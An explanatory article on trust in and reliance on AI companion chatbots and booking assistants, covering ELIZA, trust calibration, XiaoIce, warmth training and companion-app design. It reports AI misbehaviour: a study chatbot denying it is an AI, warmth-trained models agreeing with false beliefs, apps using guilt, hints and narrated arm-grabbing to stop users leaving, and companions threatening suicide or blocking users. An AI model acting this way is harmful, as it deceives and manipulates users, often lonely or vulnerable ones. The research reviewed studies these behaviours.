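# Trust in and Reliance on AI Companions and Personal Assistants

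## What companion chatbots and booking assistants are, and what trust and dependence mean

AI companions and personal assistants are computer programs that people talk to in ordinary language, by typing or by voice. People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. Booking assistants carry out tasks such as reserving a table, buying a ticket or making a payment. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study how far people trust these systems, how much they come to rely on them, and how that reliance affects their judgement, memory and mood.

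A user might tell a companion chatbot that her sister has cancelled a visit again. The chatbot replies with a few sympathetic lines, mentions that the same thing happened in March, and asks how she is taking it. Nothing outside the conversation has changed. Another user might ask a booking assistant for a table for two near the station on Friday at eight. The assistant lists two restaurants with space, he picks one, and the assistant submits the reservation and shows a confirmation number. The restaurant is now holding a table in his name, and if the assistant entered Saturday by mistake, he will find out when he arrives on Friday.

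One product often serves as both companion and assistant. Someone can ask a chatbot to find a flight home for a funeral and, in the next message, start talking about the person who died. Most current systems are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it can produce consoling messages as readily as restaurant lists. Developers turn the model into a companion mostly by adding a persona and a memory of past conversations, and into an assistant mostly by connecting it to calendars, shops and payment services. People now use conversational AI for companionship and relationship advice as well as for information and technical help, as Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*.

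### From ELIZA to the general-purpose chatbot

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the chatbot ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. *ELIZA* (1966) fully explains how the program works, which Weizenbaum hoped would dispel its magic. The program scans a typed sentence from left to right for keywords. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into pieces and stock phrases that reuse some of those pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", a template finds "you" and "me", keeps the text between them, and inserts it into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat any other word in place of "hate" the same way. If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content or returns to something the user typed earlier.

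The best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because it let the program converse without any knowledge of the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient will assume that the therapist has a reason for asking, rather than that the therapist knows nothing about boats. Users likewise supplied the understanding that the program lacked.

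Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, added an often repeated anecdote about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum took this as proof of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. But she may simply not have wanted her employer to read over her shoulder, which explains the request just as well. Either way, she had typed something private into a machine within minutes. In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

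In *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) found through archival research that the famous published dialogue, in which an unhappy young woman talks to DOCTOR about her boyfriend and her parents, exists in several versions that someone tidied before publication. Later writers often merge this woman with the secretary, without good evidence that they were the same person. The story gave its name to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than is there.

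Some of Weizenbaum's contemporaries drew the opposite lesson. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who had worked with Weizenbaum for a time, argued that patients in state hospitals were lucky to see a therapist once a month, so a program available at any hour was an improvement, whatever its drawbacks. People still make both arguments about companion chatbots.

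For decades afterwards the two developed separately. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, which began as an app in 2010, and Amazon's Alexa handled short commands to set a timer, report the weather or make a phone call. Companionship became a product of its own with Replika, which Eugenia Kuyda released in November 2017. Her company, Luka, had until then mainly offered a chatbot that recommended restaurants. Kuyda says Replika grew out of a program she had made from the text messages of a friend who died in 2015. The free version offers a "friend", and subscribers can have a "partner", "spouse", "sibling" or "mentor".

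Large language models brought companion chatbots and booking assistants together again. Older systems needed people to write rules for each type of request, whereas ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, could respond to almost anything a user typed. Services such as Character.AI used the same technology to let people create their own characters and talk to them. Other developers connected models to websites and payment systems, so the same chatbot can discuss a holiday and buy the ticket.

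### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary for studying trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and ship navigation. Trust is a user's belief that a system will do what the user needs when the outcome is uncertain. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that the field still builds on, Lee and See instead define trust as a partly emotional attitude that grows out of such beliefs, and they add that the person must have something to lose. Reliance means following the system's advice or letting it act, whatever the user believes about it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to reliance if circumstances allow.

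Circumstances often keep people from relying on a system they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Similarly, a person may be quite sure that a booking assistant would reserve the right table, but still phone the restaurant because the call is quicker than setting up an account. Someone may also think an assistant is good at planning trips but plan her own because she thinks she is better at it. Reliance without trust is just as common. A traveller whose flight has been cancelled may let an assistant rebook it while doubting that it will manage, because the queue at the desk is long and only three seats are left on the next plane. Colby's hospital patients would have been in a similar position. Counts of how often people use a system and questionnaires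 about trust therefore measure different things.

Calibrated trust matches how dependable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust typically leads to over-reliance, which means following or delegating to a system when it is wrong or does worse than the user would. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust typically leads to under-reliance, which means not using a system that would have done better, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

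Trust also needs to attach to the right part of the system, a property Lee and See call specificity. This is hard with a general-purpose chatbot, which may be dependable on restaurant opening hours and poor on refund rules but sound the same on both. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how users respond to this problem. They gave 240 American adults ten items each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, all with help from what looked like one AI system. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on pictures. For each item, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct solution and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

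For every ten points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher. Within a task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence) prescribes. The experimenters treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational. This seems too strict, because a system that makes grammar mistakes may well make mistakes with itineraries too, and participants had no way of knowing otherwise. Revising too little within a task is harder to justify, because participants saw the right answer every time. Real users of a booking assistant usually don't get that feedback until they travel.

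### When a check is worth a minute

Suppose a booking assistant enters the wrong date on 2 percent of bookings, and a user is about to let it buy a non-refundable 400-dollar ticket that would be worthless with the wrong date. The expected loss is 0.02 × 400 = 8 dollars. Checking the date against the calendar before paying takes a minute, which is worth 50 cents to someone who values an hour at 30 dollars. The check therefore saves that person a net 7.50 dollars on average, and it is worthwhile for anyone who values their time at less than 480 dollars an hour.

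The same assistant, with the same error rate, might instead reserve a free table on an ordinary weekday. If a wrong date means walking to the restaurant next door, and the user would pay ten dollars to avoid the nuisance, the expected loss is 20 cents and the 50-cent check is not worth making. Checking is worthwhile for this user only when an error would mean a loss of more than 25 dollars, as it probably would for a birthday dinner at a restaurant with a two-month waiting list.

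This calculation is correct only if the check catches the error every time. If a tired user notices only half of the wrong dates, the check on the ticket saves 4 dollars instead of 8, which is still plenty. But a user who reads the date in the assistant's summary instead of on the airline's payment page may catch nothing, because the summary can show the right date when the order has the wrong one. In general, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error, times the loss it would cause, times the chance that the check catches it, exceeds the cost of the check.

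The user's trust is the same in both cases, and rightly so, because the assistant is wrong one time in fifty in both. Only the sensible degree of reliance differs. Miscalibrated trust does harm because the user calculates the expected loss with the wrong error rate. A user who believes the assistant is wrong one time in a thousand will put the expected loss on the ticket at 40 cents and skip the check to save 50 cents, when the expected loss is actually $8.

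### Needing the chatbot

The woman whose sister cancelled is not waiting for a correct answer, so if she talks to the chatbot every night, its error rate cannot show whether that is too much. Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or company and feeling distress when it is unavailable. One way to distinguish it from reliance on competence is to imagine a week-long outage. A person who relies on a booking assistant would grumble and make some phone calls, while a person who depends emotionally on a companion would miss it somewhat as people miss each other. That person may already know the chatbot gets facts wrong, so making it more accurate would not change the dependence.

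Trust still matters here, but it rests on different grounds. Lee and See distinguish trust based on what a system has done (performance), how it works (process) and why its makers built it (purpose). They compare trust based on purpose to faith in a friend's good intentions. Between people, that faith usually develops last, after a long record of keeping promises. With machines, it can come first. In one experiment they review, operators who had read a description of a controller's purpose trusted it on that basis from the start. An app advertised as a caring friend invites the same kind of trust on the first evening. Lee and See also note that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies only those of its designers, so people who have faith in a companion chatbot's goodwill are at most placing faith in the company that made it.

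### Treating a program as a person

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford argued that people do something similar with computers without meaning to. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a review of how users differ in their responses to chatbots, reports that users in this research returned a computer's politeness, judged it by gender stereotypes and favoured a computer on their own "team", while denying that a computer deserved this treatment.

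A classic 1994 experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them, and displayed praise for its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. With ten students in each group, those who stayed at the same computer gave it 5.6 out of 10, as if to be polite, while those who moved gave it 4.5. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and got 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar attributes the original effect to novelty and expects it to disappear for chatbots too once people are used to them. The paper also suggests that participants may have been polite in both rooms because people now assume all computers share data.

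*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* takes the other side, because chatbots are still new and have far stronger social cues than desktop computers did. That view seems more likely to be right for now. The failed replication is strong evidence against the old claim that everyone responds socially to every medium, but it used a computer that called itself "this computer" and that each participant used only once, so it has little bearing on a program that remembers details about a user's family.

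Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on harmless subjects. Afterwards, 68 percent rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and three quarters rated it as conscious. Yet when the researchers asked people to describe in their own words what had seemed human or not, fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. Participants more often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32 percent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 percent) and how fast it responded (23 percent). The share who rated it as conscious was probably so high largely because the questionnaire mentioned consciousness.

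In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants reported more trust in automation after using a chatbot that many of them described as warm and attentive, and the paper warns that such trust can be misplaced. A before-and-after comparison alone cannot show whether trust rose because the chatbot was warm or simply because it worked. To isolate the effect of humanlike design, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran a second experiment that randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to more or less humanlike versions of a chatbot. The most humanlike version had a first name, an informal tone, varying delays and a good deal of empathy. People rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the plainest version, but no more competent. The team measured trust with questions and with a game played for real stakes. More humanlike design did not consistently raise trust, and design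 choices that raised it in one country could lower it in another.

Lee and See describe an older experiment which also suggests that people delegate differently to machines and humans. In a simulated pasteurisation plant, participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was a human colleague but was actually the same controller. Trust better predicted whether they handed over control when they thought they were dealing with the machine. One explanation is that they felt the final responsibility stayed with them.

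### What each kind of study can show

Researchers can test a chatbot without users by sending it prepared messages and scoring the replies. These tests show what the software does under known conditions and are easy to repeat when a new model comes out, but they don't show how a person would react to the replies.

Randomised trials compare people assigned by chance to different chatbots, or to a chatbot or a diary, so that differences in outcome can be attributed to what they received. These trials are the best evidence on causes, but most last between a few minutes and a month, and four minutes of small talk is too short to test emotional dependence. Lee and See similarly note that trust built over long experience in a real workplace may not appear in a simplified laboratory task. In scenario surveys, people state what they would let an assistant buy. These surveys can cover purchases that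 no ethics board would let an experimenter make with a participant's money, but they measure intentions rather than actual reliance.

Surveys of existing users reach people who have talked to a companion chatbot for years. If the heaviest users are the loneliest, a single survey cannot show whether loneliness led them to the chatbot or the chatbot kept them from other people. Records of real conversations and completed tasks, often available in enormous numbers, show what people did rather than what they remember doing. But these records don't cover what happens after the user closes the window, and the companies that hold them decide who can see them.

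Individual cases, such as a lawsuit after a death or a booking that went wrong, can document one person's conversations in detail and prove that a certain kind of harm is possible. They cannot show how common that harm is, or what would have happened to that person without the chatbot. The story of Weizenbaum's secretary is also this kind of evidence, since it describes one woman on one afternoon and comes from Weizenbaum, whom she had asked to leave.

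## How companion chatbots are built, and tests of what warmth does to their answers

A companion chatbot's language model bases its reply on far more text than the user's message, including a persona, notes on past conversations and sometimes a goal for the session. Developers have usually also trained the model to sound kind. Most of these ideas are older than large language models, and Microsoft's XiaoIce combined nearly all of them in the 2010s.

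### XiaoIce and the length of a conversation

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a companion that users would grow attached to over months. It had attracted 660 million users in five countries by the time *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) described how it worked. To choose a persona, the designers analyzed the conversations of millions of people, excluded those who swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests, and found that most of the rest were young women. So they made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny.

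At each turn of a conversation, XiaoIce's dialogue manager chose one of more than 230 skills, such as comforting, discussing music or booking tickets, to produce the reply. Another module estimated the user's emotion, intention, opinions and background. If the conversation had stalled, XiaoIce brought up something new, and if the user was talking freely, it mostly encouraged them to go on. In one published conversation, a user says that a woman has just turned him down. XiaoIce falsely replies that, by coincidence, someone turned it down today too, and he goes on to tell the whole story.

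XiaoIce's team judged their chatbot by conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges before the user stops, because chat has no task to complete, unlike booking. They treated chat as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which a program repeatedly observes the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The designers look for a policy, or rule for picking actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. Here the reward was a longer conversation, and XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session.

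The XiaoIce team averaged the number of turns per conversation over one to six months. A program can stretch a single conversation by asking "what do you mean?" after every message, but its users would have left by the end of that period. The team also added skills that shorten conversations, such as ticket booking, because they expected a useful companion to earn more trust. But a count of turns doesn't show whether a user enjoyed a long conversation or was unable to stop. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that the longest session in China ran to 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours. The developers took such sessions as a sign that users valued XiaoIce. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 29 hours may well value it, but may also be in serious trouble.

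### Learning sympathy from examples

A model can also learn to respond sympathetically by imitating people, if developers can find enough sympathetic text. Ordinary internet conversation is a poor source, since much of it is callous. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, therefore hired 810 American crowdworkers to produce 24,850 short conversations, which they released as the EmpatheticDialogues dataset. In each conversation, one worker chose an emotion word from a list of 32, such as "lonely", "proud" or "ashamed", described a time when they had felt that way, and then told the story to a second worker, who responded without seeing the word or the description. The average conversation had about four messages of fifteen words each. When the speaker's word was "sad", listeners most often used the words "sorry", "oh" and "hear".

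The team used these conversations to improve models already trained on Reddit. One version writes its own reply. Training raises *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the human listener's reply *y* given the conversation *x* so far. Another version picks a ready-made reply. It turns the conversation and each candidate reply into vectors (lists of numbers), multiplies their matching entries, and adds the results to get the dot product. It then picks the candidate with the highest dot product. Training adjusts the vectors until the replies people gave score higher than replies from other conversations. Human judges found the models that used the new data more empathetic than models trained only on internet conversation.

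A model trained this way learns how a kind stranger responds for a message or two. The dataset does not record whether the speaker felt better the next day or whether any advice was sound, but researchers kept using it. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) applied reinforcement learning to the same conversations, so the model learned from scores for its replies as well as from examples.

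### One sad message, step by step

Suppose the woman whose sister keeps cancelling visits types "Jo cancelled again. I don't know why I bother." Companies publish little about how their products would handle this message. But in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) describe how they built "Day", a companion chatbot, for a month-long study with 22 adults. Commercial apps probably work in broadly the same way.

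The software first places a description of the persona before the conversation, and it must do this for every message because the model retains nothing between replies. Day's description called for a consistent character who talks like a friend, refers to past conversations and is curious about the user's life. It also instructed the model to pass as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) describes how a Character.AI user can type in a celebrity's name and have the service write the rest of the profile.

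For memory, many systems store short notes about the user and search them with the same dot product that Rashkin and colleagues used to pick replies. Real vectors have hundreds of entries that nobody can interpret, but suppose there were only two, one for family and one for disappointment, and the message about Jo was (0.8, 0.6). A note that Jo also cancelled in March, at (0.9, 0.4), scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. A note about the mother's birthday, at (0.9, 0), scores 0.72, and one about a failed driving test, at (0.1, 0.9), scores 0.62. If there is room for two notes, the model receives the ones about March and the birthday. The birthday may be the reason for the visit, but if it is unrelated, mentioning it in the reply could seem odd.

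Day had a large model spend 30 to 40 seconds reading the user's entire history at the start of each session, instead of running such a search. The model wrote an updated profile of the user, advice on how to talk to them, a few relevant memories and some goals for the session. A faster model then received these notes with every message.

Users notice when a companion's memory works. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a 23-year-old interviewee said her companion would suddenly bring up a small detail from days before, which made her feel he had "genuinely remembered" it. The software had probably retrieved the detail because that line of stored text scored highly at the time.

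The system also has to detect that the message is sad. XiaoIce had a dedicated module for this, and Rashkin and colleagues tried running the message through an emotion classifier and adding its top predictions, as words, to the start of the text. A large language model rarely needs this extra step. Its training data contains so many replies to messages like "I don't know why I bother" that consoling words are already the likely continuation, and the persona makes them even more likely.

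The model now generates its reply one word or part of a word at a time. The reply expresses sympathy, mentions March and ends by asking how she is taking it. That question may come from an explicit instruction. Yun and colleagues instructed Day to stay on a subject and keep probing in some sessions, and to get bored and change the subject in others. Participants sometimes felt pushed by the probing, and took the changes of subject as a sign that Day had "a mind of its own". When the researchers revealed these instructions at the end, some participants felt more in control and others were disenchanted.

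After the reply, the software may save a new note about Jo. The next morning, a timer can prompt the model to write first and ask whether she has heard from her sister. To her it will look as if the companion had been thinking about her overnight, though only the timer was running. Users don't always welcome these messages. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees was visiting her real-life boyfriend when her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else.

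If she speaks instead of typing, an older system converts her speech to text and its text reply to speech, so the tremor in her voice is lost. Newer models can take in and produce sound directly, so the tremor can affect the reply, and the reply can be soft and slow. XiaoIce already had a voice mode in which both sides could talk at once.

### Why ratings reward warmth

Most chatbots go through another round of training, on people's preferences. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second program that gives each reply a score *r*, so that the scores predict the choices:

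*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The chatbot then learns to write replies that score highly. Suppose one reply to a medical question is correct but plain, and another is warm but wrong. One rater in five spots the error and picks the correct reply. The others can't tell, and 70 percent of them pick the warm one. The wrong reply wins 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of the comparisons, so its score is higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Training will favour it, although no rater knowingly preferred a wrong answer. A thumbs-up button in an app can have the same effect, since users often ask because they don't know the answer.

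Raters have good reason to like warmth, though. Someone who says she feels worthless and gets a list of facts will probably close the app, so even accurate facts won't help her. Rashkin and colleagues cite research linking a caring attitude to better results even in practical conversations, and they expected the same of chatbots. Zhou and colleagues built XiaoIce to meet needs for affection and belonging, and argued that a consistent personality earns users' trust because they know what to expect. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, who is autistic, had a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have a family that didn't understand it either. The claims were false, but he said the conversations helped his mental health and were worth the 40 dollars.

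Developers now aim for warmth in general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic aims for a "warm relationship" with users, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. In tests of 100 models, relationship-seeking behaviour has also become more common. OpenAI withdrew one personality update to GPT-4o because it had made the model more sycophantic.

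### Making five models warmer

Comparing commercial chatbots can't show how warmth affects accuracy, because they differ in too many other ways. In an experiment published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues instead tried to change only the style of five models. They used GPT-4o, two versions of Meta's Llama, one Mistral model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The researchers picked 1,617 real conversations that people had donated, spread evenly over factual, technical, creative, advice-seeking and other requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their content, and compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that the content was the same. They then trained each model on two passes through the rewritten conversations. To measure warmth, they calculated how much more likely a reply was after words like "My friend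 said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the replies warmer.

The original and warm models then answered the same questions: 500 trivia questions, 500 that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.43 points.

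Summaries of this experiment often confuse percentage points with relative increases. If an error rate rises from 10 to 17 percent, it rises by seven percentage points, or 70 percent. On average, errors rose by 60 percent relative to each task's starting rate. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the reported averages and presumably describes the worst combinations of model, task and message.

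The researchers also added a personal remark to each question, such as the user saying they felt down. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals with each addition.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors of the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Any emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| A remark about how much depended on the answer | 7.4 |
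| Admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Of the single remarks tested, expressions of sadness harmed the answers most, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. In the paper's example of a false belief, a user says she is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. Companion chatbots are likely to receive messages like this, since people often turn to them when they are unhappy and have already formed a view of what went wrong.

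Several checks make it likely that warmth caused the extra errors. Retraining of any kind can damage a model, so the team retrained three of the five models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. Warm replies were also shorter (734 characters against 877), but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those standard tests would therefore have missed most of the problem.

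### Must warmth cost accuracy?

Every question in the experiment had an answer that was both kind and true, so the task itself did not force a chatbot to choose between the two. For example, a chatbot can tell a user that it is sorry she feels low and that the Earth is round.

The team's definition of warmth probably made the result worse. Their rewriting instructions called for empathy, informal language and words like "we", but also for "validating language". Training on thousands of validating replies teaches a model to validate, so it isn't very surprising that the model then agrees with false beliefs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the warm models also made more errors on plain questions that contained nothing to agree with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, where people soften bad news and tell white lies, so a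 model that learns to be warm may also learn to be less honest. Raters who reward warmth could strengthen the pattern, but they can't have created it here, because this retraining used no ratings.

When the researchers instructed three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, the drop in accuracy was smaller and less consistent. On prompts containing false beliefs, though, accuracy still fell by up to 12 points in one model and 14 in another. The team proposes training models on examples of warm disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but did not test either approach.

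The results probably mean that a chatbot can be made warmer without becoming less accurate, but that the simplest way of doing so reduces accuracy. Small companion developers will often use that method, while large companies have more elaborate training and could avoid much of the loss. All five models date from 2024, and the size of the effect in current products is unknown. It also matters how often users combine a personal confession with a factual question, because the experiment always combined them. Only experiments with people can show how a chatbot's agreement affects those who ask it for personal advice.

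### What the apps reply to a goodbye

A warm reply can be inaccurate unintentionally, but a reply that keeps a user from leaving is more suspicious. Many companion apps make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, and all three bring in more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) observed that users who say goodbye give the app a chance to keep them talking. In three collections of real conversations, between 11 and 23 percent of conversations included a farewell, and among the longest conversations the share could exceed half.

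The team then tested six apps, with 200 goodbyes each. The paper calls these 1,200 farewells real, but GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then sending a prepared line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged the replies and agreed almost every time. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies used some form of emotional manipulation: 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so the share over all 1,200 is 31 percent.

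To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, recording their predictions and planned analysis beforehand. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, then send a goodbye. Jessie answered at random with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the apps (some replies used more than one tactic) and what participants did after receiving it in the experiment.

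| Reply to the goodbye | Share in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Hurt at being left ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hinting at something still to tell | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in narration | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
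| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The often-quoted figure of 14 times more engagement comes from one comparison. People who read that Jessie wanted to say one more thing sent 3.4 more messages than the neutral group, which is over 14 times that group's average of 0.23. The multiple is so large mainly because hardly anyone answers a neutral farewell. They also stayed about 80 seconds longer. Some of their messages were just people asking what Jessie wanted to say, since they practically had to reply to find out.

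Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other lines. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely. One person offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST" after Jessie, the chatbot, role-played grabbing them by the arm. These participants clearly felt they should be polite to a chatbot, although the old finding that people are polite to computers may have failed to replicate on a desktop machine.

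Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so the tactic doesn't require a bond between the user and the companion. The experiments are weaker evidence about people who do have one. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had their own reasons to leave, and they had known Jessie for fifteen minutes at most. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find its plea much harder to ignore, or easier because she has heard it before.

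In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these goodbyes and said how they would react. The clinging and grabbing goodbyes made them considerably more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The hint, which had held people longest, made no difference to either, so developers have little reason to remove it.

### Companions that resist being left

A chatbot has more chances to keep a user from leaving over a long relationship than at a single goodbye. For the interviews published in September 2026, Chen and Hiniker spoke to 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Some had used companion apps, others ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. When one man told his companion he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. A woman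 who had decided to delete her app after an exam hesitated when she read its farewell. Another said her companion got angry and blocked her. Making up with it used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more.

In the most serious case, a companion on Character.AI told a 21-year-old woman what not to wear to a party and threatened to kill itself when she wanted to end the relationship. She was frightened enough to avoid such relationships afterwards. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a novel she had not read, so the threat may have been in keeping with the character rather than a way to retain customers. But the service had no effective safeguard against it.

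Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems are "designed to hold onto their users", but chat excerpts show how conversations went, not what a company intended. The study also can't show how common such conduct is, because it had only sixteen participants, some of them recruited because they had posted about their relationships. A model trained on many love stories will produce jealousy and pleading without anyone asking for them. Still, developers choose which conduct to train away, and Flourish's clean record in the farewell test suggests that they can train away this kind. Some invented stories were also welcome. When a woman who felt lonely while travelling sent her companion a photo, it recommended a nearby restaurant where it claimed to have eaten on a business trip. She knew the story was made up, but she found the restaurant and said she no longer felt alone.

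Joshi and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, have compiled a wider list of such designs. They started from the literature on "dark patterns", which steer users against their own interests, and listed 37 that could occur in chatbots. The list covers the collection of personal data, misleading information, prolonged use, false emotional connection and pressure to spend money. Replika, for example, rewards users for logging in on consecutive days and has shown a user blurred "romantic selfies" that only paying customers could see clearly. ChatGPT's reminder to take a break has a large black button for carrying on and a faint line of text for stopping.

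Some entries in the catalogue stretch the idea of a dark pattern. For example, the researchers include ChatGPT and Claude asking for a room's dimensions before suggesting furniture, which a good salesperson would also do. The catalogue lists possible patterns, with examples where the team found them, so it can't show how often users encounter each one. But it rightly includes general-purpose chatbots. A Virginia state report, the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), likewise finds no useful policy distinction between products sold as companions and other chatbots that people use as companions.

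Some video games get players to pay to avoid losing what they have already earned. Joshi and colleagues had not yet seen this pattern in any chatbot, but a companion app could use it by threatening to erase its memories of a user unless she upgrades. Keeping the notes about Jo would cost the company almost nothing, and after a year of evening conversations she might pay a lot to keep them.

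## How booking assistants turn a request into a transaction

Unlike a companion chatbot, a booking assistant has to change a record that belongs to someone else, such as a restaurant's table plan or an airline's passenger list. A well-written reply is not evidence that it has made the change. There are a dozen or so small steps between the request and the confirmation, and the user sees few of them.

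### A table for four on Friday

Suppose a user types "Get us a table for four on Friday, under $50 a head" on a Tuesday. The model first turns this into a list of constraints: four people, Friday 11 December, at most $50 each. The list may be wrong, since the user might have meant $50 including drinks and service. If the assistant states its interpretation before continuing, the user can correct it.

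Constraints that the assistant adds are harder to notice. *Goodbye endless searches* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes how Amazon's Alexa+, which books tables through the reservation platform TheFork, uses details from earlier conversations. If a user once mentioned that Marco is vegetarian, Alexa+ takes that into account when the user asks for a table for the two of them. If Marco has since gone back to eating meat, the user won't see the restaurants that Alexa+ left out.

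The request also lacks a time and a neighbourhood. Assistants built before large language models handled gaps with a fixed form, whose fields engineers called slots: restaurant, date, time, number of people. The program matched the user's words to slots, asked a scripted question about each empty one, and submitted the form when it was full. It therefore always asked for a missing time. But it had no slot for a price limit, or for "somewhere my father can hear us", so it ignored such wishes or apologised for not understanding.

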